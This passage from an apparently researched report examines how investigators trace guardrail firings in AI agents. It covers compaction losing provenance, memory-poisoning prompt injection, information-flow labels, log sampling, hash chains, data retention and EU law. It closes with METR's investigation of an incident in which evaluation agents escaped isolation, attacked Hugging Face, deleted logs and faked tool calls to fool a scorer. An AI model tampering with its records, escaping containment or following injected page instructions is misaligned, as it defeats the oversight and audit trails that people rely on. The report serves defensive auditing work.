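| Claude Fable 5 | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.10 |

Suppose the request goes to Opus 5.5 and has 20 segments of 5,000 tokens each. Deleting the last segment leaves 95,000 tokens, which the provider can read from the cache for about $0.02. Deleting the first segment also leaves 95,000 tokens, but the provider can't read them from the cache because the request no longer starts with the same text, so they cost $0.38.

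Deleting each segment in turn costs $7.60 without caching. With a cache entry at the end of every segment, the provider can read an average of half the remaining tokens from the cache, and the total falls to about $3.99. The agent's run may have created those entries already, but they expire quickly. Creating them again costs roughly $0.50, because Anthropic writes entries only at breakpoints and allows four breakpoints per request. These figures exclude the cost of the answers and don't account for any refusals that Anthropic doesn't charge for.

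Testing longer and shorter opening portions of the request, as PromptLocate does, makes much better use of the cache because every test exactly matches the start of the original request. Once the cache entries exist, the input for the five runs needed to search 20 segments costs at most $0.10. Delta debugging benefits less because it often tests a later part of the request without the text before it.

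A developer who can call the guardrail separately avoids the model's charges. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (AWS, June 2026) describes a new interface that runs individual safeguards at any point in an agent's work and returns numeric severity and confidence scores. The main model's prompt cache shouldn't affect such a test. The developer has to select the safeguards and thresholds that applied when the guardrail originally fired, because the interface doesn't use a saved guardrail configuration.

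## Can the trigger be traced after text has been summarised, translated or masked?

An agent can summarise, translate or mask text before a guardrail checks it, so the guardrail can fire on words that don't appear in any file, web page or message the agent read. The investigator then has to work out which original text the flagged words came from.

### One sentence on its way to a guardrail

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to research account lockouts, and the agent fetches a web page about testing them. The table shows what happens to one sentence from that page until a guardrail fires on a much-altered version several days later.

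| Step | The text at this point | What usually gets lost | Record that would keep the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches the page | "On a test copy of your site, try fifty wrong passwords and confirm that the account locks." | The page itself, if its owner edits it | Address, time, hash and a saved copy |
| Software cuts the page into chunks | The same sentence | The heading and nearby paragraphs | Start and end positions in the saved copy |
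| Compaction summarises the session | "Check the lockout by trying 50 wrong passwords." | "Test copy" and the page's address | The full transcript, and the source of each statement |
| The agent saves a memory | "Test login security by trying many passwords." | The link to the summary | The summary's ID and the original source, stored with the memory |
| A later session loads the memory | The same memory | The connection to the first trace | The memory's ID and a span link |
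| The main model briefs a subagent | "Run a password-guessing test on the login page." | The fact that a memory suggested the test | Every segment the main model had received |
| A guardrail fires on the subagent's request | The same briefing | Everything before the briefing | The scored text and the origin of each segment |

The page's author recommended a check on a test copy of the reader's own site. The words "test copy" disappeared during compaction, which may be why the guardrail fired. If so, part of the cause is something the agent left out, and deleting segments from the flagged request would not reveal it. Such omissions seem to be common. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which compaction kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set.

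Software copies the sentence when it fetches the page, splits the page into chunks and loads the memory, so a good log can link those steps exactly. A model rewrites the text during compaction, when it saves the memory, and when it briefs the subagent. The log shows only what the model received at those steps, so the investigator has to test each rewrite separately, for example by removing the memory and having the main model write the briefing again. If each of the three tests is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 73% of the time.

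Compaction is particularly likely to break the link. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the prompt that Codex uses for compaction. Codex tells the model to include "any critical data, examples, or references needed to continue", but doesn't tell it to record the source of each statement. After compaction, the agent sends the model only the compacted text, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains, so searching later requests for the page's original wording will find nothing. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agents often compact well before they reach the model's limit, so the link can be lost in runs of ordinary length.

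Developers may also lack a reason to keep the original text. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested four frontier models on three sets of long tasks, and one of the methods saved the full text to a file before compacting it. No method consistently outperformed an ordinary summary. An agent may therefore work just as well without the file, but an investigator would need it.

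When an agent has memory, an input can affect its behaviour days later, in a task on a different subject. Shah and Kathrotia describe an attack in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved the page's instructions to memory, and later recalled them on other websites. They also cite a study of how agents merge memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model tested, the merged memory kept a claim but dropped the limits on how far the agent should trust the claim's source.

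To fix this, they propose recording the ID, hash and trust label of every segment that goes in or comes out at each point where text moves. They add that a developer must keep the original conversation as long as any memory drawn from it survives. If the programmer's company deleted transcripts after 30 days but kept memories indefinitely, it could trace a guardrail firing on day 31 to the memory but not to the original conversation.

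### What survives each kind of change

Reversible changes allow an exact map between old and new positions. Base64, an encoding that turns files into plain characters, converts every three bytes into four characters, so characters 401 to 404 come from bytes 301 to 303, ignoring line breaks. A tokeniser can record where each token starts and ends in the text. If a template puts 200 characters before a message, character 950 of the result is character 750 of the message.

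Selective changes, such as retrieval and truncation, keep the words of a passage but drop the text around it. An investigator can usually find the passage by searching the saved source, unless the same sentence appears on several pages. But the loss of the surrounding text may have affected the score. A heading that read "For use on your own test server" would have made the lockout advice look less harmful.

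Summarising, translating or paraphrasing text leaves only a many-to-many link between the sources and the output. One sentence of a summary can combine five sources, and one source can affect several sentences. A translation is usually easier to trace than a summary because the sentences tend to stay in order, although a translator may split or merge them. A classifier may also score the translation differently from the original, so the log should contain both.

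### When a guardrail masks text

Masking replaces sensitive text, such as an email address, with a placeholder. Only someone who kept a list of the replacements can reverse it.

Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* describes masking in a gateway, software that passes requests between applications and model providers. If a guardrail is set to mask personal data and the provider is Amazon Bedrock, Bedrock masks each match and sends the masked prompt to the model. With any other provider, the gateway stops the request before it reaches the model and returns the company's message for blocked input. The same rule and prompt can therefore produce a slightly odd answer with one provider and a refusal with another.

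On Bedrock, three versions of one prompt could exist, as in this invented case where the logging software also removes personal data.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| What the guardrail scored | Login failed for alice@example.com and bob@example.com |
| What the model read | Login failed for {EMAIL} and {EMAIL} |
| What the log saved | Login failed for [removed] |

Replaying either of the last two versions would not trigger the guardrail, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the guardrail had fired at random. The model's version also uses the same placeholder for both people, so the model can't tell whose login failed. If the model then writes something that triggers an output guardrail, masking may be part of the cause.

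When a guardrail masks an answer, Redpanda's gateway sends a person the masked text as an ordinary reply, but sends an agent an error containing it. If the guardrail acts after the answer has begun streaming, the agent receives the masked text in the stream instead. The agent's history could then contain text that looks like the model's own but that the guardrail changed.

Where to look for evidence also depends on the provider. When the gateway runs the guardrail itself, its audit log includes the guardrail's name and whether the result was blocked or masked. When Bedrock runs it, the audit log doesn't link a block to the guardrail, and Redpanda directs developers to the request's transcript.

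### Experiments on attribution after a summary

Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how well a model's citations still support its answers when software shortens its sources. A small open model answered 944 factual questions from retrieved passages and cited the text it had been given. A second model judged whether each citation supported the answer. Mody scored the citations twice, first against the shortened text and then against the original passages.

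| How the software shortened the passages | Share of text kept | Citation precision against the shortened text | Citation precision against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Selected whole sentences | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Deleted individual tokens | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Wrote a summary | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Someone who checked the citations only against the summary would think summarising had made them much more reliable. Mody calls this "attribution laundering". The equivalent mistake for a guardrail would be to trace a firing only as far as a sentence in the summary.

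Deleting tokens leaves the remaining words unchanged, but citations from the shortened text did as badly when checked against the original as citations from the summary. Mody's software recorded where each selected sentence came from but kept no such record when it deleted tokens. Recording positions while shortening the text seems to matter as much as keeping the original words.

The low scores partly reflect failures to find the sources. For text without recorded positions, Mody's software looked for original sentences with similar wording and used the judging model to check whether each one supported the text. It found a source for only 41% of the summary text on average, and it could miss a statement that was supported only by two sentences together. No person checked the model's judgements. The experiment also measures whether a passage supports an answer, and a passage can support an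 answer without having influenced the model.

Asking for sources in the summary is of limited help. *MIRAGE* (2026) compared summary formats on 100 questions and measured attribution and how well the answers were grounded in the evidence. Attaching a file path to every fact raised one model's attribution score from 79 to 95, but grounding rose only from 44 to 47. A free-form summary with the same paths scored 94 on attribution, so the strict format added only one point. On a larger model, attribution fell from 53 to 52 and grounding from 38 to 34.

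*REMORY* (2026) instead adds a learned supplement, which isn't ordinary text, to the summary. On 92 questions about long document collections, the supplement raised a combined measure of citation precision and recall by 4.04 points, while the share of relevant findings in the answers barely changed. This suggests that some information about sources can survive compaction, though an investigator probably couldn't read it directly.

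*Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) checks the summary during compaction, while the original is still available. A judging model scores how likely each entry is to have come from a tool's output or the previous summary, and software removes low-scoring entries. This should keep invented statements out of the agent's history. However, the score doesn't identify an entry's source, and because the previous summary counts as a source, an entry can pass even after its link to the original text is lost.

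These experiments test whether a model or a scorer can find supporting text after a summary, and none of them involves a guardrail. Finding the text that pushed a classifier's score over its threshold is a harder problem.

### Tracing influence through a whole run

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, come closer to the lockout example. Their software, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's log after the run and looks for untrusted text that affected a later tool call, such as sending an email. When the agent saves a memory, NeuroTaint stores the source's label with it and restores the label when a later session loads the memory. It then tries several tests, starting with the cheapest:

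1. NeuroTaint adds a unique code to text as it arrives, where the developer controls that text, and looks for the code in the tool call.
2. It looks for shared wording.
3. It compares the source and the tool call by meaning, with the same technique as answer caches that accept similar prompts. For long sources, it also compares one passage at a time.
4. If nothing matches, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call.

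The last test can catch a page that changed what the agent did without contributing any words. Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 invented scenarios. In half of them, untrusted text affected the tool call.

| Evidence needed to find the link | Scenarios | Found |
|---|---|---|
| The unique code | 15 | 15 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 |
| One passage of a long source | 15 | 15 |
| Similar meaning in different words | 85 | 75 |
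| An effect on the decision only | 40 | 37 |

NeuroTaint also raised 16 false alarms among the 200 scenarios with no link between the source and the tool call, mostly where the two were about the same subject. Seven of the ten reworded cases it missed had been paraphrased several times. The lockout sentence also went through several rewrites, so it would be among the harder cases. The figures don't separate translation from other rewording.

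These are good results, but Cai and colleagues built the test set themselves. The fourth test is also only a language model's prediction, which is weaker evidence than rerunning the agent. A developer could use NeuroTaint for guardrails by treating the flagged text, instead of a tool call, as the end of the chain. That would show how the page led to the briefing, but the developer would still need a deletion test to show which words of the briefing triggered the classifier.

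### Labels that travel with the text

Another approach is to attach labels to text when it arrives and update them during the run. Information-flow control, a security technique from the 1970s, does this with a simple rule. If a program produces z from x and y, then z gets the combined label:

ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y

Each ℓ is a label, and ⊔ means "combine". *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of label. With trust labels, anything produced from untrusted text is untrusted. With labels that list permitted readers, only people on both lists may read the result. With labels that list possible writers, the lists are merged. If Ann and Ben could have written x, and Ben and Cal could have written y, then any of the three could have contributed to z. Writer labels are the most useful for a trace because they list everyone who might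 be responsible.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, works as follows:

1. Software labels each tool result as it arrives.
2. If the result is less trusted than the conversation, FIDES stores it in a variable, and the main model reads only the variable's name.
3. The main model can pass the variable to a tool, or have an isolated model summarise it. The summary goes into a new variable with the combined label.
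4. The main model can also open a variable, but the conversation then takes on that variable's label.
5. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy.

In the lockout example, FIDES would keep the web page in a variable, and a summary of the page would inherit the page's label. If the memory software saved that label too, the text would stay linked to an untrusted source however the model reworded it.

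CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the plan from the data more strictly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes it as an interpreter that runs a model-written plan and enforces policies on each step. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the plan can't depend on what the tools return. If a guardrail flags the choice of tool in such a system, the investigator can rule out the web page as the reason for that choice, although the page's text could still be in the data passed to the tool.

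Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, without any attacks, and measured the percentage of tasks each agent completed.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent, with label checks | FIDES, with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
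| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple average falls from 84% for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES, but label checks stopped every attack in the benchmark that violated the policies, while 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. Costa and colleagues say in their introduction that hiding text in variables reduces utility by only 6.3% when the checks are off, but their results show a drop of 23.7 percentage points, which matches their table.

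Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, report that FIDES and CaMeL lower performance on the same benchmark by up to 30%. They argue that the usual comparison is unfair because ordinary agents often need a person to approve risky actions. PRUDENTIA, their successor to FIDES, gives the main model information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent.

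PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse an untrusted text, which changes its label to trusted. This saves the user from approving ten actions separately, but it could mislead an investigator. If the programmer had endorsed the lockout page, everything the agent produced from it would look as trustworthy as the programmer's own message. The log should therefore keep the original label and record who changed it.

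### When every label applies

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls the main weakness of these labels "label explosion". Nobody can yet reliably tell which parts of a request a model used, so the safe assumption is that it used all of them. If an agent summarises 12 web pages, every sentence of the summary gets 12 labels. If a later session combines that summary with nine files, everything the model writes gets 21 labels. The labels leave out no possible source, but they are no more helpful than a list of everything the agent read.

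More detailed labels don't solve this. FLOWSEAL, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), tracks the IDs of individual records instead of using a single mark for untrusted data. An ID is more useful for tracing than an "untrusted" mark, but the set of IDs still grows with every record the agent reads.

Shah and Kathrotia list several ways to keep the labels apart, and the 12-page example shows how far each would help.

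- **Separate summaries.** Summarising trusted and untrusted text separately removes the nine files from the suspects but leaves all 12 pages. A summary for each page would have one label, until a model merged the summaries.
- **Placeholders.** The agent can replace old tool results with placeholders and reload them when needed. Nothing gets rewritten, so each page keeps its own label. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which this solved as many programming problems as summarising did, at lower cost. But a model that reloads several pages and writes notes on them mixes their labels again.
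- **Variables.** Isolating text, as FIDES does, keeps the main conversation's label short. It helps less when the agent has to read the text to decide what to do. Costa and colleagues put 44% of the banking tasks in that group, but only 5% of the workspace tasks.

Another option is to keep exact quotations with their sources. A quotation would have preserved the words "test copy". In Mody's experiment, selecting whole sentences hardly reduced citation precision. But quotations take up more space than a summary, and the answers got worse as Mody allowed less text.

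The most promising approach for tracing is to test which inputs influenced a summary and shorten its label to match. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the messages that influenced a model's response, then generates the response again from only those messages. If two of the 12 pages are enough to produce a good summary, the new summary needs only those two pages' labels. Dropping the other ten labels is safe because the model didn't receive those pages when it wrote the new summary. However, the agent has to do this during the run and make extra model calls for every summary. An investigator can later test which pages mattered but can't shorten the labels that the agent has already passed on.

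### Reasoning that outsiders cannot read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool. A provider may hide this text, or return it encrypted so that the application can send it back with the next request but can't read it. In the lockout example, the developer's log would contain the memory the model received and the briefing it wrote. The model might have decided to call the check a "password-guessing test" in its hidden reasoning, which only the provider could read. In Solozobov's pilot, reasoning was the only property that was opaque in all six traces.

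If a guardrail scores the reasoning as well, the trigger may be in text the developer can't read. A hash of the encrypted block can show only that two requests contained the same reasoning. Hidden reasoning would probably also weaken NeuroTaint, which is designed for logs that include the reasoning.

But readable reasoning wouldn't settle the question either. Shah and Kathrotia warn that a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so they have the surrounding software write the audit records. An investigator can still test the hidden step by rerunning it with and without the memory. Suppose the main model writes the briefing 20 times each way, and proposes password guessing in 18 of the runs with the memory and one of the runs without it. The memory clearly made a difference, whatever the reasoning was. Each rerun has to start before the model first read the memory, because an encrypted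 block written later may repeat the memory's contents.

Models that a company runs itself can have a similar problem with deleted text. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of cases where an agent abandons a line of work and removes it from the conversation. In 25 of 63 cases, stored computation from the removed text still changed the model's decision. Rebuilding the stored computation fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in serving sessions that keep their state between turns, and less in prompt caches that require an exact match. If a developer replays a request on such a server without starting a new session, text that isn't in the log may still influence the result.

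## Can an auditor rely on the record?

In most of the examples so far, the investigator had a complete and accurate log. An auditor may arrive months later, work for neither the developer nor the model provider, and have to determine whether the log has gaps or false entries.

### What sampling leaves out

Storing every trace is expensive, so companies often keep a random sample. Suppose an agent completes a million runs a month, a guardrail fires in 500 of them, and the tracing software keeps 1% of runs. The software selects which runs to keep as they start, before anyone knows whether the guardrail will fire, so it keeps traces of only about five of the 500 firings. If a user complains about a particular block, there is a 99% chance that the software didn't keep its trace. If a fault caused 100 false alarms, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of them.

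To fix this, the software can wait until a run ends and keep every run in which a guardrail fired.

| Rule | Runs with a firing | Runs without one | Total stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1% at random | About 5 of 500 | About 9,995 of 999,500 | About 10,000 |
| Keep every run with a firing, and 1% of the rest | All 500 | About 9,995 of 999,500 | About 10,495 |

The second rule stores only about 5% more runs, but the software has to detect when a guardrail fires. Anthropic's refusals arrive with an HTTP success code, so a rule that keeps runs with errors would discard the runs that contain them. The software also has to hold each run's spans until the run ends, which can take hours for an agent.

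Even then, part of the evidence may be in another run. In the lockout example, no guardrail fired in the session where the agent read the web page, so that session's trace has only a 1% chance of being kept. The same is true of runs where the guardrail missed an attack. The rule also distorts counts, because runs with a firing make up 4.8% of stored runs but only 0.05% of all runs. To estimate the true rate, an auditor has to count each stored run without a firing 100 times.

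A stored trace may still lack the message text, since OpenTelemetry leaves it out by default. Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trust OS*, note that monitoring platforms record inputs and outputs only in some configurations. They designed their automated audits to check a company's settings without ever taking in prompts. Such an audit can show that a guardrail was on, but not why it fired.

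An auditor should also ask which settings and limits applied at the time. Solozobov notes that developers can turn off tracing in OpenAI's agent toolkit and that the tracing product LangSmith caps a trace at 25,000 recorded steps.

### What a hash chain proves

A hash chain reveals whether someone has changed a log after the fact. The hash of each entry covers the entry's own text and the hash before it:

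h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁, entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂, entry 3)

Here H is the hash function. Suppose a guardrail with a threshold of 0.50 scores the login-bug request at 0.52 and blocks it. An employee later changes the recorded score to 0.92 to make the block look less doubtful. The table uses short invented hashes.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text search returned the penetration-test report | a41c | a41c |
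| 2 | The guardrail scored the request 0.52 | 7be0 | 19d3 |
| 3 | The guardrail blocked the request | c85f | 602a |

Changing entry 2 changes its hash and therefore the hash of entry 3. But an employee who can edit the log can also replace the old hashes with new ones, and the chain will look valid again. To detect this, the auditor needs a copy of the original final hash, c85f, from somewhere the employee couldn't reach, such as a customer or an outside service that received it when the guardrail fired. That copy won't match the final hash in the altered log, which is 602a.

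The chain doesn't prove that entry 1 was true when the software wrote it. If the search tool reported the wrong file, the chain preserves the mistake. The chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. If the software never recorded a second search, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. An auditor can look for omissions by comparing the log with a separate record. For example, if the provider's bill lists 300 model calls and the log lists 297, three calls are missing from the log.

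### Keeping the agent away from its log

An agent that can write to its own log can delete evidence by accident or by following instructions on a hostile web page. It may also have its own reason to delete evidence, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

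*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, examines the records of that incident. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, the records of their actions and reasoning. These agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and fail them for cheating.

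Some agents edited or deleted log files they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI recorded those by a different mechanism. However, at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked tool calls, so they did not match what had happened. METR found only small and obvious tests, but warned that it might have missed subtler ones.

A hash chain would not have detected the fake entries, because they were already false when the software recorded them. The software that runs the tools and reports their results therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, as well as the log file. The auditor can also compare the agent's version with a second record made elsewhere, such as a network log.

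### Who holds the evidence

An auditor can't use a record they can't get, even if it is complete and genuine. When a provider runs the guardrail, someone other than the auditor usually holds the evidence.

| Evidence | Provider | Developer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full request | Until the provider deletes it | If the developer logged it | Usually only the typed message |
| Text the provider added | Yes | No | No |
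| The classifier, score and threshold | Yes | Usually only a category | At most a notice |
| Where each segment came from | Rarely | If the developer logged it | Sometimes, for their own files |

In the login-bug session, Anthropic could rerun the classifier without the penetration-test report and compare the scores, but it wouldn't know that a colleague had saved the report in the project folder. The programmer's company could find that out but has no scores to compare. A full explanation requires information from both companies and a request ID to match their records.

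A cloud company can be a third party. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts customers send to its Fable models through Amazon Bedrock stay in AWS, and those sent through Google Cloud stay with Google.

### How long the provider keeps prompts

Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the terms in force in November 2026. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires Anthropic to keep them. For a limited time, eligible customers can use these models in their own internal applications with zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store the text after processing it.

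Anthropic describes Opus 5 as compatible with zero retention. The classifiers still run under zero retention, so a guardrail can fire on text that Anthropic doesn't keep. If the developer hasn't saved the request either, nobody can replay it.

Retention rules can also stop a request on their own. According to AWS's *Data retention*, Bedrock returns an error if an account set to zero retention calls a model that requires retention. In a July 2026 bug report, *IDE Chat doesn't provide response after selecting Fable 5*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported getting no answer after accepting Anthropic's retention terms. Cursor replied that the prompt had never reached the model. An auditor who counted either event as a guardrail firing would look for a trigger that didn't exist.

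The case for deleting an agent's records is strong because agents read so much that other people wrote. A single request may contain a customer's medical details, a colleague's emails and a password left in a file. Those people didn't choose to send anything to a model provider. Every stored copy can leak, and some companies have rules about who may see legal or financial material.

One reason to keep prompts is that, without the text, a person can't contest a false alarm and a company can't prove an attack. Anthropic keeps them mainly because, it argues, some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. It says that its staff can't read retained conversations by default, and that a "tamper-proof log" records every time an approved reviewer opens one. Anthropic doesn't explain how that log works, so outsiders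 have to take this on trust, although eligible customers can get audit logs of access to their data.

If the developer has saved the request, a trace suffers less when the provider deletes its copy, because the only losses are any text the provider added and perhaps the score. Anthropic's retention terms cover prompts and outputs but don't mention classifier scores. A score, a threshold and a version number contain very little personal information, so a provider could keep them much longer than the prompt.

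### Hashes and customer-held storage

A provider could also keep a hash of the deleted request. If the developer appeals and supplies the text, the provider can check that it matches the hash and run the classifier again. This works only if the developer's copy is exact and the provider still has the old classifier. A plain hash of a short text isn't private, because someone who suspects that a message contained only an email address can hash likely addresses until one matches. Adding a key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the key stays secret.

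Encrypted storage preserves the text itself for a limited time. Whoever holds the key can make every copy unreadable by destroying the key. The time limit is a weakness because an agent's memory can outlast the text it came from. Keeping flagged runs longer would help, with a modest loss of privacy when only 500 runs in a million are flagged, but the text of an earlier run that looked harmless would still expire on the usual schedule.

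Both large providers are moving towards storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews Private Safety Processing, a system that keeps content on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys. Automated checks look for misuse across related requests, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content in an appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that early customers were testing the system.

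Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar plan, with a gradual rollout from autumn 2026. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account and receive alerts directly. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security team has to staff the alert queue.

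These systems improve tracing by giving the customer both the text and the alert. But neither company promises to reveal the passage or score behind a real-time refusal, and revealing them could still help attackers probe the guardrail. The systems also make an outside auditor dependent on the customer, who may be the party under investigation.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging rules apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in listed fields such as recruitment, education and biometrics, and AI built into certain regulated products. The rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but they usually wouldn't cover an ordinary coding agent.

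Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, monitor it after sale, and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system.

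None of the three articles requires anyone to identify the input that triggered a guardrail. Article 12 comes closest. It requires logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, to include the input data that led to a match. That identifies the image but not the part of it that produced the match, and the rule doesn't cover other high-risk systems. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests using logs to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour, but this is engineering advice on meeting Article 12, whose wording is broader.

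*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For a guardrail, that would mean also recording who reviewed an alert and whether they dismissed it.

The duties haven't started yet. The Omnibus, a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It moved the duties' start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed fields, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

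The most useful evidence could also be gone before the six months end. In the recruitment example, the "provider" under the Act would usually be the company that built the screening agent, not the one that supplied the model. The agent's builder would have to keep its own logs for six months, but the model supplier might delete its copy of the prompts after 30 days.

### METR's investigation as a test

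METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how hard an audit can be even when a company cooperates. METR had to establish what a very large number of agents had read, written and done. It wasn't tracing a guardrail's decision, because OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity classifiers for the evaluation. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

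OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR checked this set against a separate record of the messages the agents had sent one another. For only three of 15 messages about the attack could it find the agent that wrote them in the set. OpenAI ran a larger check and estimated the set's coverage at roughly 30%.

OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied about 1,200 of their transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time METR sampled 100 messages and found the exact action behind 93 and the likely agent behind another six. METR estimated that its records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. An auditor of guardrails could copy this check by sampling refusals from a provider's usage records and looking for each one in the developer's traces.

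There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and nobody could read them all in six days. METR had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol search them for 12 kinds of behaviour, using roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers interfered with the search until the company gave METR access without them. Anyone who audits guardrail firings with a guarded model should expect the same problem, because text that triggered one guardrail may well trigger another.

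The analysis agents wrote more than a thousand pages, so METR could check only part of their work. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The search for faked tool calls missed some that METR knew about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled the investigators.

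The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR estimated the action times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. When it tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours off. An error that large could make an agent appear to act on a message before anyone had sent it.

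METR also couldn't prove that the message records were unaltered. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held them. METR thought significant changes were unlikely. If someone had stored a hash of the records outside that system on 13 July, METR could have checked whether anyone later changed the messages recorded by then.

OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It took no payment apart from the credits, but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial decisions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called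 OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary.

METR has called for broader investigations that also look for causes in a model's training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects these to take weeks or months. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside the agreed scope in August, so METR didn't test whether the classifiers would have stopped the attack. It thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.
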